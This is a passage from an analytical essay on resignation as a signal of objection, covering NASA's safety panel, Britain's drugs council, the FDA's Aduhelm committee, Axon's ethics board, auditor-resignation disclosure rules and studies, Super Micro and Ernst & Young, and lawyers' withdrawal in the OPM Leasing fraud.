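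The change of charter came almost a year before the critical report, so NASA's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the removals couldn't wait. John Stewart, one of the consultants, studied cuts to NASA's workforce. He said that much of his recent research at two space centers went unused because NASA dropped him in the middle of the panel's reporting cycle. Norris Krone, a member, said it was unusual to remove people from such a group midterm. Kauderer's resignation is an example of how little one adviser can achieve by leaving. It didn't bring the others back, and it became national news only after seven astronauts had died.

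### All nine resign

In August 2003 the Columbia investigators reported that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel lacked influence. Senate appropriators said that the panel had missed danger signs and that NASA should reconstitute it. On September 10 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, told a House hearing that he found this a "very compelling argument". He said that the panel had not been diligent enough, and that even if it had been, NASA would not have been inclined to follow its advice (House Committee on Science, *NASA's Response to the Columbia Report*, 2004). Twelve days later all nine members and both consultants resigned.

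The panel members gave different reasons for resigning. The chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote to O'Keefe that leaving would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). In CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit*, she also described "a very big sense of frustration". After the accident, the panel had recommended a crew escape system for the shuttle and a safety officer who did not report to the managers running the flight, but NASA was not receptive. Another member, Arthur Zygielbaum, said NASA was still doing little about safety flaws on the International Space Station. *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003) also reports complaints that members counted legally as NASA employees and so were less independent than they wanted to be.

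The two explanations are compatible. People who feel ignored and expect to lose their seats in a reorganization have good reason to resign before that happens, and to be polite about it. Frustration seems the more informative explanation because most of the panel was new. Six of the nine members had left in 2002, so at least six of the nine who resigned in September 2003 had joined since then. NASA had described the newcomers as bringing fresh skills and ideas, implying that the earlier members were stale. If that had been the only problem, their replacements should have got on better.

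Zygielbaum also used his departure to warn outsiders. The next day he said that three incidents had threatened the station's crew, all linked to poor coordination between the United States and Russia, according to *Former ASAP member concerned about ISS safety* (2003). In one, a Russian cargo ship attached to the station had fired its thrusters the week before.

O'Keefe named a new panel on November 18, eight weeks after the resignations. One of its nine members had served on the old panel. The new members were to report every quarter instead of every year, serve two-year terms that NASA could extend to six years, and get technical support from the agency's new engineering and safety center. NASA (2003) also revoked procedures that had built up around the panel's work and restored the panel's original charter. Senate appropriators had asked for much of this before anyone resigned, so the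 resignations probably made the change faster and less awkward but didn't cause it. The shuttles never got the crew escape system that the old panel had recommended, and they flew without one until they retired in 2011.

### David Nutt and the British drugs council

British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's legal class, but they don't have to follow its advice. In 2008 the council advised keeping cannabis in class C, the least serious category. The government moved it to class B in January 2009 anyway.

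That October, David Nutt, the psychiatrist who chaired the council, published a lecture arguing that cannabis was less harmful than alcohol or tobacco and criticizing the reclassification. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him on October 30, saying that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Two members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days. Three more left on November 10 after the council met Johnson, while about 25 members stayed.

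Johnson did not reinstate Nutt. In January 2010, about 11 weeks after the dismissal, he appointed the pharmacologist Les Iversen as interim chair. In March the government published principles for the treatment of scientific advisers, promising to respect their academic freedom. The principles also included a clause that ministers and advisers should not act to undermine mutual trust. Polly Taylor, the council's vet, thought that a minister could use this clause against any adviser who disagreed in public, and she resigned too.

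Her departure caused a legal problem that had been only a possibility after the earlier resignations. The 1971 act that created the council required it to include people with experience in each of six fields, one of them veterinary medicine. The council was about to recommend banning mephedrone, a stimulant then on open sale, and critics asked whether it could lawfully advise on anything without a vet. It recommended the ban anyway, and Parliament passed it in April. Eric Carlin, who thought the council had rushed the decision under political pressure, became the seventh member to resign.

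In 2011 Parliament abolished the six guaranteed fields but kept the minimum of 20 members. The government said it wanted more flexibility in choosing experts. Scientists worried that a future home secretary could appoint a council with very little scientific expertise. The change also removed the only real leverage any of the seven had, because a single specialist can no longer put the council's legal standing in doubt by resigning.

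### Three advisers and an Alzheimer's drug

Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug it later sold as Aduhelm, early because they seemed to be failing. It then reanalyzed the data and found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined more slowly. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a committee of outside specialists whether that trial, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight members voted no, one voted yes and two were uncertain.

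The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug because it changes something reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Here that was the amyloid plaque in patients' brains, which the drug reduced. Officials had told the committee in November that they were not using plaque in this way, so the members never voted on the basis for the approval.

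Three of the committee's 11 members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within three days of the decision. In his letter, Kesselheim called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Knopman had sat out the November meeting because he had worked on one of the trials, which makes him harder to dismiss than most critics.

The FDA did not reverse its decision, but in July it narrowed the recommended use to patients with early disease. The acting commissioner, Janet Woodcock, also asked for an independent investigation of her staff's dealings with Biogen, though this came ten days after the news site STAT reported an unofficial meeting between a Biogen executive and a senior FDA official. A congressional inquiry concluded in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities".

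Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most Americans with Alzheimer's, did the most damage to the drug. In April 2022 it decided to pay for Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. Few other patients could afford it, even after Biogen had halved the price from $56,000 a year, and in January 2024 the company announced that it was dropping the drug. Medicare's officials had the trial data and the committee's published vote, which would have existed without the three resignations. The resignations added publicity, and the letters explained to a wide audience how the FDA had changed its reasoning.

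The committee met again in March 2022 to consider a drug for another disease, and in June 2023 its voting members unanimously backed lecanemab, a later Alzheimer's drug with better trial results. Members who stayed after Aduhelm could therefore publicly distinguish a weak case from a stronger one, an opportunity the three who left had given up.

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers and community advocates in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police pilot of a drone that carried a Taser.

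On May 24, 2022, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools. Axon's AI ethics board had not reviewed that plan and said so publicly the same day. On June 6 nine of its dozen or so members announced their resignations, writing that they had lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner. Axon paused the project at about the same time.

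Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not. This fits their stated reason, since they objected both to the drones and to an announcement that made their review pointless. If only the eight opponents had left, Axon would have kept four advisers who had all voted for the pilot, and could have claimed the support of its whole remaining board.

The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the wider reaction. Civil liberties groups and many others attacked the idea within hours, and Smith knew the board was in revolt before he announced the pause. Still, no other case here has such a short gap between a resignation and a reversal. Axon does not appear to have put a Taser drone on sale since.

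### Panels in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, 11 of the 12 members of the board that oversees the US government's Fulbright scholarships resigned. They said the State Department had unlawfully overridden them by canceling awards to scholars they had already selected and subjecting about 1,200 foreign recipients to an unauthorized review. The board claimed more than an advisory role because the law gives it the job of choosing the scholars. The department did not back down, and an official called the resignations a political stunt and pointed out that President Biden had appointed the members.

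The Czech government decided in May 2026 to move responsibility for human rights, gender equality, national minorities and related subjects from the Office of the Government to three ministries, along with the staff who support six advisory councils. According to ČT24's *Z lidskoprávních rad vlády rezignovalo kvůli přesunu agend 53 expertů*, 53 members of the councils and their committees had resigned by June 30, an estimated third of the total. They said they had proposed compromises and received no reply by the agreed deadline. They also feared that experts attached to one ministry would no longer be able to deal with problems that involve several. Tünde Bartha, the head of the Office, said the new model was better and would work very well, and the move was going ahead when the members left.

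In these two years, the American government has more often closed panels before their members had a chance to resign. Texas Public Radio's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a count in the journal Nature. One was a committee on long COVID, whose 14 members received notice before they had held a meeting. The White House said the committees it dissolved were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

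In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He named eight successors two days later. In December the new members voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. An official who wants a different panel would welcome a mass resignation, since he would not have to dismiss the members or defend doing so. Being fired did protect the old members from the accusation that they had abandoned their posts.

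### Did it matter how many left?

| Body | Left | Afterwards | What became of the disputed decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA safety panel, 2003 | 9 of 9, and 2 consultants | New panel in 8 weeks | NASA did not build the escape system |
| British drugs council, 2009–10 | 7 of about 30 | New chair in 11 weeks | Nutt's dismissal stood |
| FDA committee, 2021 | 3 of 11 | Same committee met in 9 months | Approval stood until Biogen gave up the drug |
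| Axon ethics board, 2022 | 9 of about 12 | New council later that year | Axon paused the drone |

Nearly all the members of both Axon's board and the Fulbright board resigned, but only Axon reversed course. The two institutions differed in how much they wanted the people who left. Axon had chosen its advisers and paid for the board because police departments and city councils are nervous about buying surveillance equipment, and losing most of the board in one day gave those customers another reason to worry. The State Department had inherited a board appointed by the previous president. NASA in 2003 was in between, because its administrator valued having a panel but had already said he wanted to remake this one.

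When only some members of a panel resign, the others remain inside to object or propose changes, as the rest of Parnas's panel did over Star Wars. But the institution can then point to those who stayed. Johnson could truthfully say that most of the drugs council was still working with him. Taylor and Carlin presumably stayed through the winter because they thought the promised principles might be worth having.

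A small group could do more by leaving if the body could not function without them, as Britain found when the vet on its drugs advisory council resigned. The terms of an outside board could provide, for instance, that the board lapses if a third of its members resign within a month, so that the company could not go on using the board's name. This would only help where the company would be embarrassed to have no board.

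### The successor bodies

NASA's rebuilt panel was no weaker than its predecessor on paper, and it seems to have been no weaker in practice. A later version of NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* has the panel report to Congress as well as the administrator, lets members serve for six years, and requires them to report urgent findings immediately. In 2010, senators closely questioned one member, John Frost, about the Obama administration's plans for human spaceflight, according to AIP's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's Observations on Key Issues* (2010).

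In February 2026 the panel called NASA's plan to land astronauts on the Moon with the Artemis III mission high risk. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* explains that NASA planned to do too many things for the first time in one flight, including docking its capsule with SpaceX's lander in lunar orbit. By June, NASA had changed Artemis III to a docking test in low Earth orbit, Edwards (2026) reports in *NASA Names Artemis III Crew for 2027 Test Mission*. The lander was years late, so NASA might have changed the plan without the panel's warning. In October the panel was preparing to ask NASA to re-examine the landing planned for the next mission, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

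The British council lost a legal guarantee of expertise but kept giving ministers advice they did not want. In 2013 it advised against banning khat, a mild stimulant that people chew, and the home secretary, Theresa May, banned it anyway. Nutt and several of those who resigned had set up their own committee on drugs in 2010, and its members published a widely reported ranking in the Lancet that year that put alcohol ahead of heroin in overall harm. Leaving freed them to publish what they liked, but ministers had no duty to consult them.

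Axon's case is the least encouraging. It replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025 it began testing facial recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada, the use that the first board had persuaded it to give up. Axon described the trial as early research. Barry Friedman, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, criticized the company for going ahead without enough public debate. If the nine had stayed, they could have objected before the trial began, although Axon had shown in 2022 that it might not consult them.

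None of these successors can veto a decision. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA to have an independent safety body that could halt launch preparations or step in during a flight, which would have helped the engineers who were asking for pictures of the wing. An earlier task force had proposed giving such a body one of three "keys" NASA would need to launch. NASA did not give its advisory panel a key, and when its own head of safety opposed the launch of Discovery in 2006, Griffin could overrule him.

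## Auditors: a resignation that must be reported

NASA could choose how much to say about why its safety panel resigned. A company listed on an American stock exchange has less freedom when it loses its auditor, the outside accounting firm that examines its accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The company can't stay listed for long without an auditor, and it must publicly announce the old one's departure within days. The auditor can then dispute the company's explanation.

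In Weisband and Franck's terms, these rules make an auditor's resignation loud and attributable, but they have been less successful at making it clear. Companies lose auditors often enough for researchers to measure how investors respond, whereas the response to the few diplomats who resign over a war is much harder to measure.

### What an American company must file

A company has four business days to report that its auditor has resigned, been dismissed or declined to stand for reappointment. It must use Form 8-K, which is for news that can't wait for the next regular report. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that the deadline has no exceptions and that companies can't put the news in their annual report instead.

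The filing must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreement from the past two fiscal years that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the disagreement had remained unresolved. The company must also disclose other "reportable events", such as the auditor telling it that its internal controls were inadequate or that the auditor could no longer rely on what management said.

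Because the company writes this account, the former auditor gets to check it. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the company must give the auditor a copy no later than the day it files, and ask the auditor for a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, saying whether the auditor agrees. The company must file that letter within ten business days. If the auditor won't write one, under SEC guidance (2008) the company should disclose the refusal.

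Until the mid-1970s, a company only had to report hiring a new auditor. If the old one left after an argument, the company could delay the news by delaying the replacement. The SEC complained in 1974 that investors sometimes waited a long time to hear about significant disagreements, and it made the old auditor's departure the event to report. Anyone setting up audits of AI developers would also have to choose whether the departure or the replacement must be reported.

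### When the auditor finds something illegal

A separate law, which Congress passed in 1995, covers auditors who come across illegal acts. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The auditor decides whether an illegal act has probably occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
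2. The auditor may then conclude that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior management has not dealt with it properly, and that this failure would justify resigning or departing from a standard audit report. If so, it reports these conclusions to the board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must either resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor that resigns must still send the report by the same deadline.

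If a board receives such a report on a Monday and does nothing, the SEC should have it by Wednesday. The auditor must report whether it resigns or stays, so it cannot leave quietly the way Curtis Ewbank left Boeing in 2015, saying nothing in public for four years. In return, the auditor is protected from private lawsuits over what the report says. Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Adopts New Audit Requirements* (1997) explains that one aim of the requirements was to expose fraud before it caused the losses that people sue over.

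The weakness is that the duty depends on the auditor's own conclusions. An auditor with strong suspicions can resign before it has investigated enough to reach the second step. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* describes such reports as rare, and this may be one reason. According to its summary, the SEC expects the rule to add only five hours of reporting work a year for all companies combined. The rule might still be useful if boards correct problems to avoid a report, but the number of reports can't show how often that happens.

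### The British statement

In Britain, the auditor gives the first account of why it left. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor that resigns from a listed company, bank or insurer must always send the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of other companies must usually do so if they leave before their term ends, though the Act exempts some routine departures, such as when the company no longer needs an audit. The statement must include details of anything connected with the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know.

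A company that receives such a statement has 14 days to send it to everyone entitled to see the accounts or to ask a court for permission not to. The court can agree only if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter". If the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, it has another week to send a copy to the public register of companies. The auditor must also send the statement to the audit regulator at the same time as to the company, and the company must normally tell the regulator what it believes the reasons for the resignation were. Failing in any of these duties is a crime punishable by a fine. A smaller company doesn't have to circulate the statement if its auditor declares that nothing needs attention.

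The Act can force an auditor to give reasons, but it can't easily ensure that they are informative. ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, has published advice on making the statements more informative, which suggests that many are not. An auditor may say little because it worries about being sued or seeming indiscreet to its other clients. American auditors are protected from private lawsuits only for reports of illegal acts under the 1995 law, so the protection doesn't cover an ordinary letter about a company's 8-K.

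### How share prices respond

Most of the research measures abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given the market's movement. If the market drops 1 percent on the day of an announcement and the company's shares drop 4 percent, the abnormal return is roughly minus 3 percent.

*Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) studied 109 auditor resignations in the United States between 1994 and 1998. In about a quarter of them, the company disclosed a disagreement over its accounting or the adequacy of its internal controls, and its shares fell. The rest came without an explanation, and the study found that they had no effect on the share price. Beneish and colleagues think most of these resulted from auditors' periodic reviews of how risky their clients were.

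They also found that when the press reported a resignation, shares rose in the auditor's remaining clients in the same industry that were also performing badly. Investors seem to have reasoned that the auditor had probably looked at those companies too and decided to stay.

In Britain, *The market reaction to auditor resignations* (Dunn, Hillier and Marshall, 1999) found that daily share prices fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few auditors had reported any problem. The size of the fall was related to the size of the audit firm that left. The paper regards resigning from a listed company as a costly signal, meaning that the auditor's objection is more believable because the auditor loses something by resigning. On this evidence, British investors treated the resignation itself as bad news, while American investors reacted only when there was a stated reason for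 it.

The period that a study covers may explain some of the difference. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that shares start to fall 60 days before the resignation becomes public and keep falling for at least 30 days afterwards. A study of only the few days around the announcement could miss most of this decline and report no effect. But the longer the period, the more likely it is that something else caused the fall, such as the poor results or missed deadlines that made the auditor nervous.

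Choi and colleagues also found that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened corporate reporting, investors reacted negatively to the specific events companies disclosed in their filings. This fits the 1990s finding that reasons matter.

An experiment avoids the problem of other causes because the researcher controls what people know. In *Does information about auditor switches affect investing decisions?*, Schneider (2015) gave participants one of five versions of a scenario about a company, which varied in whether the auditor had left, how, and what reason was given. Participants rated the risk of investing and then divided $10,000 between the company and a safe money market account. Those who read that the auditor had changed rated the company as riskier and invested marginally less. Whether the auditor had resigned or been dismissed made no significant difference, and disclosing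 a disagreement had no effect.

That last result conflicts with both American market studies. Share prices mostly reflect the trades of active investors, who have their own money at stake and so have more reason to learn what a "disagreement" means in an 8-K. The experiment may be better evidence of how ordinary readers react to the news, and they seem to notice little beyond the auditor's departure.

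### Resigned or dismissed

An auditor that is about to resign may warn the company, which can then dismiss it first, and the filing would report a dismissal. An auditor that leaves for an innocent reason, perhaps after giving months of notice, would be reported as resigning, although the first departure is much worse news. Departures from government raise the same problem. Sheri Mecklenburg retired "under protest" from a job that she said she had not left voluntarily.

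*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), a working paper, reproduces filings that show how little their wording can reveal. In July 2016 American Electric Power replaced Deloitte with another large firm after competitive bidding. In June 2015 Skoda Minotti resigned as auditor of Abakan, which took a month to find a replacement. Both companies declared, in nearly identical legal language, that there had been no disagreements and no reportable events.

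The paper therefore uses timing as a second clue. A company with a new auditor ready can announce the departure and the appointment in one 8-K. A company caught unprepared has to file one for the departure and another when it finds a replacement. Among 3,186 auditor changes between 2000 and 2016, companies reported 724 as resignations and used two filings for 944. The two groups overlapped only partly, with a correlation of 0.36. When there was a gap between auditors, its median length was 14 days, and a quarter of the gaps lasted more than 43 days.

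A 2008 doctoral thesis by Lynch, which the paper summarizes, found that shares fell by an average of 2.28 percent when a company announced an auditor's departure without naming a successor, and recovered only slightly when it named one. The average fall was 2.86 percent if the company called the departure a resignation and 1.06 percent if it called it a dismissal. Shares did not fall significantly when one filing covered both the departure and the successor.

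In the working paper, reported resignations with two filings were the only combination associated with both a high risk of bankruptcy and probable manipulation of the accounts. "Probable manipulation" means a high score on a formula for detecting suspicious patterns in a company's accounts. The formula flagged more than half of the companies in the sample, and that many can't plausibly have manipulated their accounts, so the result links these resignations to a warning sign, not to proven misconduct.

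Research on dismissals has firmer evidence because it uses errors that companies later had to correct. Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, describes a study by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens on the timing of auditor dismissals. Companies usually choose an auditor in the first half of their fiscal year. Those that dismissed their auditor later in the year had twice the odds of having to correct their accounts within two years, and four times the odds of a serious weakness in their internal controls. What companies said about the dismissals predicted little once the study accounted for timing. Burks advises investors to pay less attention to what companies say about a dismissal and more to when they announce it.

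### How much a resignation should change one's mind

A sacrifice is an informative signal only if it is easier to bear for someone with a real objection. Suppose an audit firm would earn $1 million profit from keeping a client. If the client is honest and healthy, the firm stays, because it expects only $100,000 in lawsuits and fines. If the client is committing fraud, the firm leaves, because it expects to lose $3 million by staying. Outsiders who see the firm give up $1 million can therefore conclude that it expected to lose more by staying.

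Now suppose a third client is honest but close to bankruptcy, and its investors will sue everyone involved when it fails. If the expected cost is $1.5 million, the firm leaves this client too. The firm's resignation reliably shows that it expected trouble, but not that the client was dishonest. Auditors do seem to leave for this reason, since resignations in the working paper's sample were more common in industries where lawsuits are frequent.

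How often auditors leave honest clients makes an enormous difference to what a resignation shows. Take 10,000 clients, of which 5 percent are misbehaving, and suppose that auditors resign from 10 percent of those in a given year. These numbers are also invented:

| | Auditors leave 1% of the others | Auditors leave 8% of the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resignations from the 500 misbehaving clients | 50 | 50 |
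| Resignations from the other 9,500 | 95 | 760 |
| Chance that a client whose auditor resigned is misbehaving | 50 of 145, or about 34% | 50 of 810, or about 6% |

In the first case, a resignation raises the probability of misconduct from 5 percent to about 34 percent, though the client is still probably innocent. In the second, the probability barely changes, because auditors are almost as likely to leave an honest client as a dishonest one.

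Suppose the auditors in this example also report a disagreement in 30 of the 50 resignations from misbehaving clients, and in about 5 percent of the others. In the first case, 35 resignations come with a stated disagreement. That is about a quarter of the total, which happens to match the share that Beneish and colleagues found. The chance of misconduct is then about 86 percent when the auditor states a disagreement and 18 percent when it doesn't. In the second case, the chances are roughly 44 percent and 3 percent. An unexplained resignation there is slightly reassuring, because an auditor with a serious complaint would probably have mentioned it.

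British investors in the study by Dunn and colleagues behaved as if they were in the first case, and the American investors of the 1990s as if they were closer to the second. That is plausible, because American business magazines and newspapers were then reporting that the biggest audit firms were dropping risky clients to avoid lawsuits. But the working paper's later American data had 724 resignations in 81,691 annual company records, about 0.9 percent a year, so auditors can't have been resigning from anything like 8 percent of honest clients. The probability still depends on how much more often they leave dishonest clients, which nobody knows because some misconduct is never discovered.

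The same calculation applies to individuals who resign. A resignation from an institution's safety staff is weak evidence of a problem if such staff often leave for better jobs and then mention their worries, and much stronger evidence if they almost never leave.

### Ernst & Young leaves Super Micro

Super Micro Computer is a Californian server maker whose sales and share price rose sharply with the demand for AI. In 2020 it paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation into its accounts, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief.

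In July 2024 Super Micro's auditor, Ernst & Young, raised concerns about transparency and internal controls, and the board set up a review. The next month a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, published a report criticizing Super Micro, and the company delayed its annual accounts. It was also reportedly under federal investigation, according to NBC New York's *Super Micro shares plunge 33% as auditor resigns*. Ernst & Young resigned on October 24, in the middle of the audit. Super Micro disclosed the resignation on October 30, the last day the four-day rule allowed.

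Ernst & Young's letter was unusually blunt. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes the firm as "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The firm wrote that, because of new information, it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it. Super Micro's shares fell by a third that day, more than ten times the average fall in Lynch's study. The company said it disagreed with the decision.

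Ernst & Young did not say what the new information was, so investors in Super Micro could rely only on its word, its reputation and the fact that it had given up a large client. Robert Pollard, by contrast, had listed the faults he saw at Indian Point, so someone with the commission's files could check whether he was right.

On November 18 Super Micro hired another large firm, BDO (Gerut, 2024, *Super Micro just hired a new auditor*). The Nasdaq stock exchange was threatening to remove the company for not filing its accounts. The search had taken 25 days, longer than the median gap but well within the usual range.

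Two weeks later the board's special committee, working with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, reported no evidence of misconduct but recommended new financial and legal leadership. The company began looking for a new chief financial officer (Wollman and Ford (2024), in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*). Its shares rose by more than 20 percent, and it said it did not expect to restate earlier accounts, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*. In February 2025 Super Micro filed the late accounts. BDO accepted the figures but concluded that the company's internal controls were not effective.

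By early 2025 the evidence on Ernst & Young's warning was mixed. Ernst & Young had been right to worry about internal controls, but nobody had shown that the accounts were false, and the committee had looked for misconduct and found none. The committee answered to Super Micro's board, which had an interest in a favorable result, although the outside firms had their own reputations to protect. The committee's finding also doesn't strictly contradict Ernst & Young's letter, because an auditor has to be able to believe what management tells it, and it can reasonably lose that confidence in people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

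In March 2026 prosecutors charged two Supermicro employees, one a co-founder, and a contractor with conspiring to violate export controls. The company says it is not a defendant or accused of wrongdoing (Supermicro, 2026). Its independent directors finished their own investigation that August.

The indictment does not prove that Ernst & Young was right about the company's leaders. The charges are unproven and concern exports, not accounting, and nothing public connects them to what the auditor learned in October 2024. A conviction would show that someone senior had been dishonest, which would make the auditor's general distrust look wiser. People who credited the General Electric engineers with foreseeing Fukushima similarly treated two different problems as one. A vague warning is especially easy to credit in this way, because almost any later scandal at the company will seem to fit it.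 If Ernst & Young had said which statements it no longer believed, the committee, the SEC and investors could have checked those statements in 2024.

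## Lawyers: withdrawing without betraying a client's confidence

Ernst & Young's resignation letter about Super Micro became public. If the company's outside law firm had left over the same worries, investors would probably have heard nothing. Lawyers must keep secret almost everything they learn while representing a client, even after they stop. They also must not help a client commit a crime or fraud, so a lawyer who discovers one has to stop helping but may not be free to tell the victims why.

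### What the model rules allow

Each American state sets its own rules for lawyers, and most adapt the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's main national body. The ABA's *Revised Resolution* (2023) contains the current model rule on leaving a client. Lawyers must withdraw if continuing would break the law or the profession's rules, or if the client keeps trying to use their services for a crime or fraud after the lawyer has explained the limits on what lawyers can do. They may withdraw for many other reasons, and need no particular reason if leaving won't materially harm the client. Wernz (2025), in *Quandaries & Quagmires*, reports that the ABA issued an opinion on that condition in April 2025. A judge can order a lawyer to stay on a pending case.

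Lawyers who withdraw must also protect the client's interests, for instance by giving notice, allowing time to hire another lawyer and handing over papers. These steps make them easy to replace, so withdrawal is a poor way to deprive a client of legal help.

A separate rule covers what a lawyer may reveal. Combined, the two rules work roughly like this:

| What the lawyer learns | Leaving | Telling outsiders |
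| --- | --- | --- |
| The client persists in using the lawyer's work for a fraud | Must | May, if serious financial harm is reasonably certain |
| The client used the lawyer's work for a fraud that is now over | May | May, to limit or repair serious financial harm |
| The client committed a fraud without using the lawyer's work | May, with good cause | Usually may not |
| The client insists on something lawful that the lawyer finds repugnant | May | May not |

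Lawyers may also reveal a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, whoever is responsible. The ABA did not add exceptions for financial harm until 2003, as *Professionalism and Power* explains, and some states never adopted them. California, for example, has no exception for financial fraud.

Before 2003 the ABA's compromise was the noisy withdrawal. Suppose a lawyer confirms to a bank in writing that a borrower's contracts are genuine, then discovers that they are forged. The lawyer stops work and tells the bank that the firm no longer represents the borrower or stands by its letter. The lawyer doesn't mention forgery, but a careful banker will stop lending and start asking questions. In 1992 an ABA ethics opinion allowed this only if the client was still using the lawyer's work in a fraud or intended to. Some lawyers objected, fairly, that this was disclosure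 under another name, since the notice is useful only if the bank guesses the secret. By Weisband and Franck's test, a noisy withdrawal is attributable and fairly loud, but deliberately unclear.

### OPM Leasing

OPM Leasing Services was a New York company that bought computers with borrowed money and leased them to large businesses. Mordecai Weissman founded it in 1970 and ran it with his brother-in-law, Myron Goodman. The initials stood for "other people's money", though its principals sometimes said they stood for "other people's machines". The company lost more money every year and hid the losses by borrowing against leases that were forged or already pledged to another lender.

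According to Quimbee's summary of *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*, the law firm Singer Hutner represented OPM from 1971, closed dozens of fraudulent financings for it and earned about $7.9 million in fees. The summary also describes substantial evidence that Andrew Reinhard, the lawyer who brought in OPM as a client, eventually knowingly took part in the fraud.

In June 1980 Goodman confessed some past frauds to another partner. Singer Hutner hired lawyers to advise it on ethics, but kept closing financings for OPM without checking the facts behind them, and some of these financings were also fraudulent. Goodman continued to play down what he had done. In September the firm voted to resign, with its advisers' approval, and misleadingly described this as a mutual decision. It did not fully cut its ties until December.

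The advisers also said the firm could not ethically warn OPM's next lawyers that Goodman might use them in the same way. The new firm, Kaye Scholer, then unknowingly helped close six more fraudulent financings. The scheme collapsed in February 1981 after someone discovered a forged signature on a lease, and OPM filed for bankruptcy the next month. Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to defrauding lenders of more than $210 million in all, according to Taylor's *Ethics and The Law*. Goodman received 12 years in prison and Weissman ten.

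The last six financings account for only part of that total, and Singer Hutner itself had closed the others. But a frank warning in September would probably have saved the lenders in those six deals, and one in June would have saved those who lent during the summer as well.

A few months later the secrets came out anyway. In June 1981 a bankruptcy judge directed Singer Hutner to tell the trustee running OPM, in confidence, what it knew. Goodman and Weissman appealed to a district judge (Weinfeld, 1981, *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc.*). The confidences belonged to OPM, the firm's client, and not to the two men who had run it, and in 1982 a higher court held that the trustee could waive the company's right to keep its lawyers' advice secret.

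### The same case under today's rules

Singer Hutner was in New York, so that state's rules would apply today. They let a lawyer reveal what is needed to prevent a client from committing a crime, and take back an opinion that others still rely on if the client is using it for a fraud. The ABA's model rules would also have covered the OPM case. Under either set of rules, the firm could have told the lenders about the fraud in the summer and Kaye Scholer in September, if it had realized the fraud was continuing. Calling the resignation mutual would probably break the separate rules against dishonesty.

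The change is smaller than it looks, however, because New York already let lawyers reveal a client's intention to commit a crime in 1980. Goodman said the frauds were in the past, and the firm chose to believe him. The ABA's 2023 amendment addresses this problem more directly by requiring lawyers to assess the facts of each case before they accept it and for as long as it lasts. One bar ethics committee thinks the ABA expects lawyers to make inquiries in too many situations. But Hinshaw's *Lawyers, Don't Be Willfully Blind to Suspected Client Fraudulent Conduct* reports that even this committee treats a lawyer who deliberately avoids finding out about a fraud as knowing about it. By that standard, a firm that heard a confession and then closed deals without checking them would have been in serious trouble, and should have withdrawn that summer.

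Still, the confidentiality rules would not have required a warning, then or now. They leave the choice to the law firm, and Singer Hutner had a large client to lose, lenders who might sue and a partner who may have been involved. Some lenders later accused the firm of complicity.

### The SEC's proposal after Enron

In a 1981 case about two lawyers, Carter and Johnson, the SEC had already said that a lawyer who learns that a client is persistently failing to make required disclosures must take prompt steps to end the failure, such as going to the board. It did not think early resignation was usually the right response, because a lawyer who stays has more chance of changing the client's mind.

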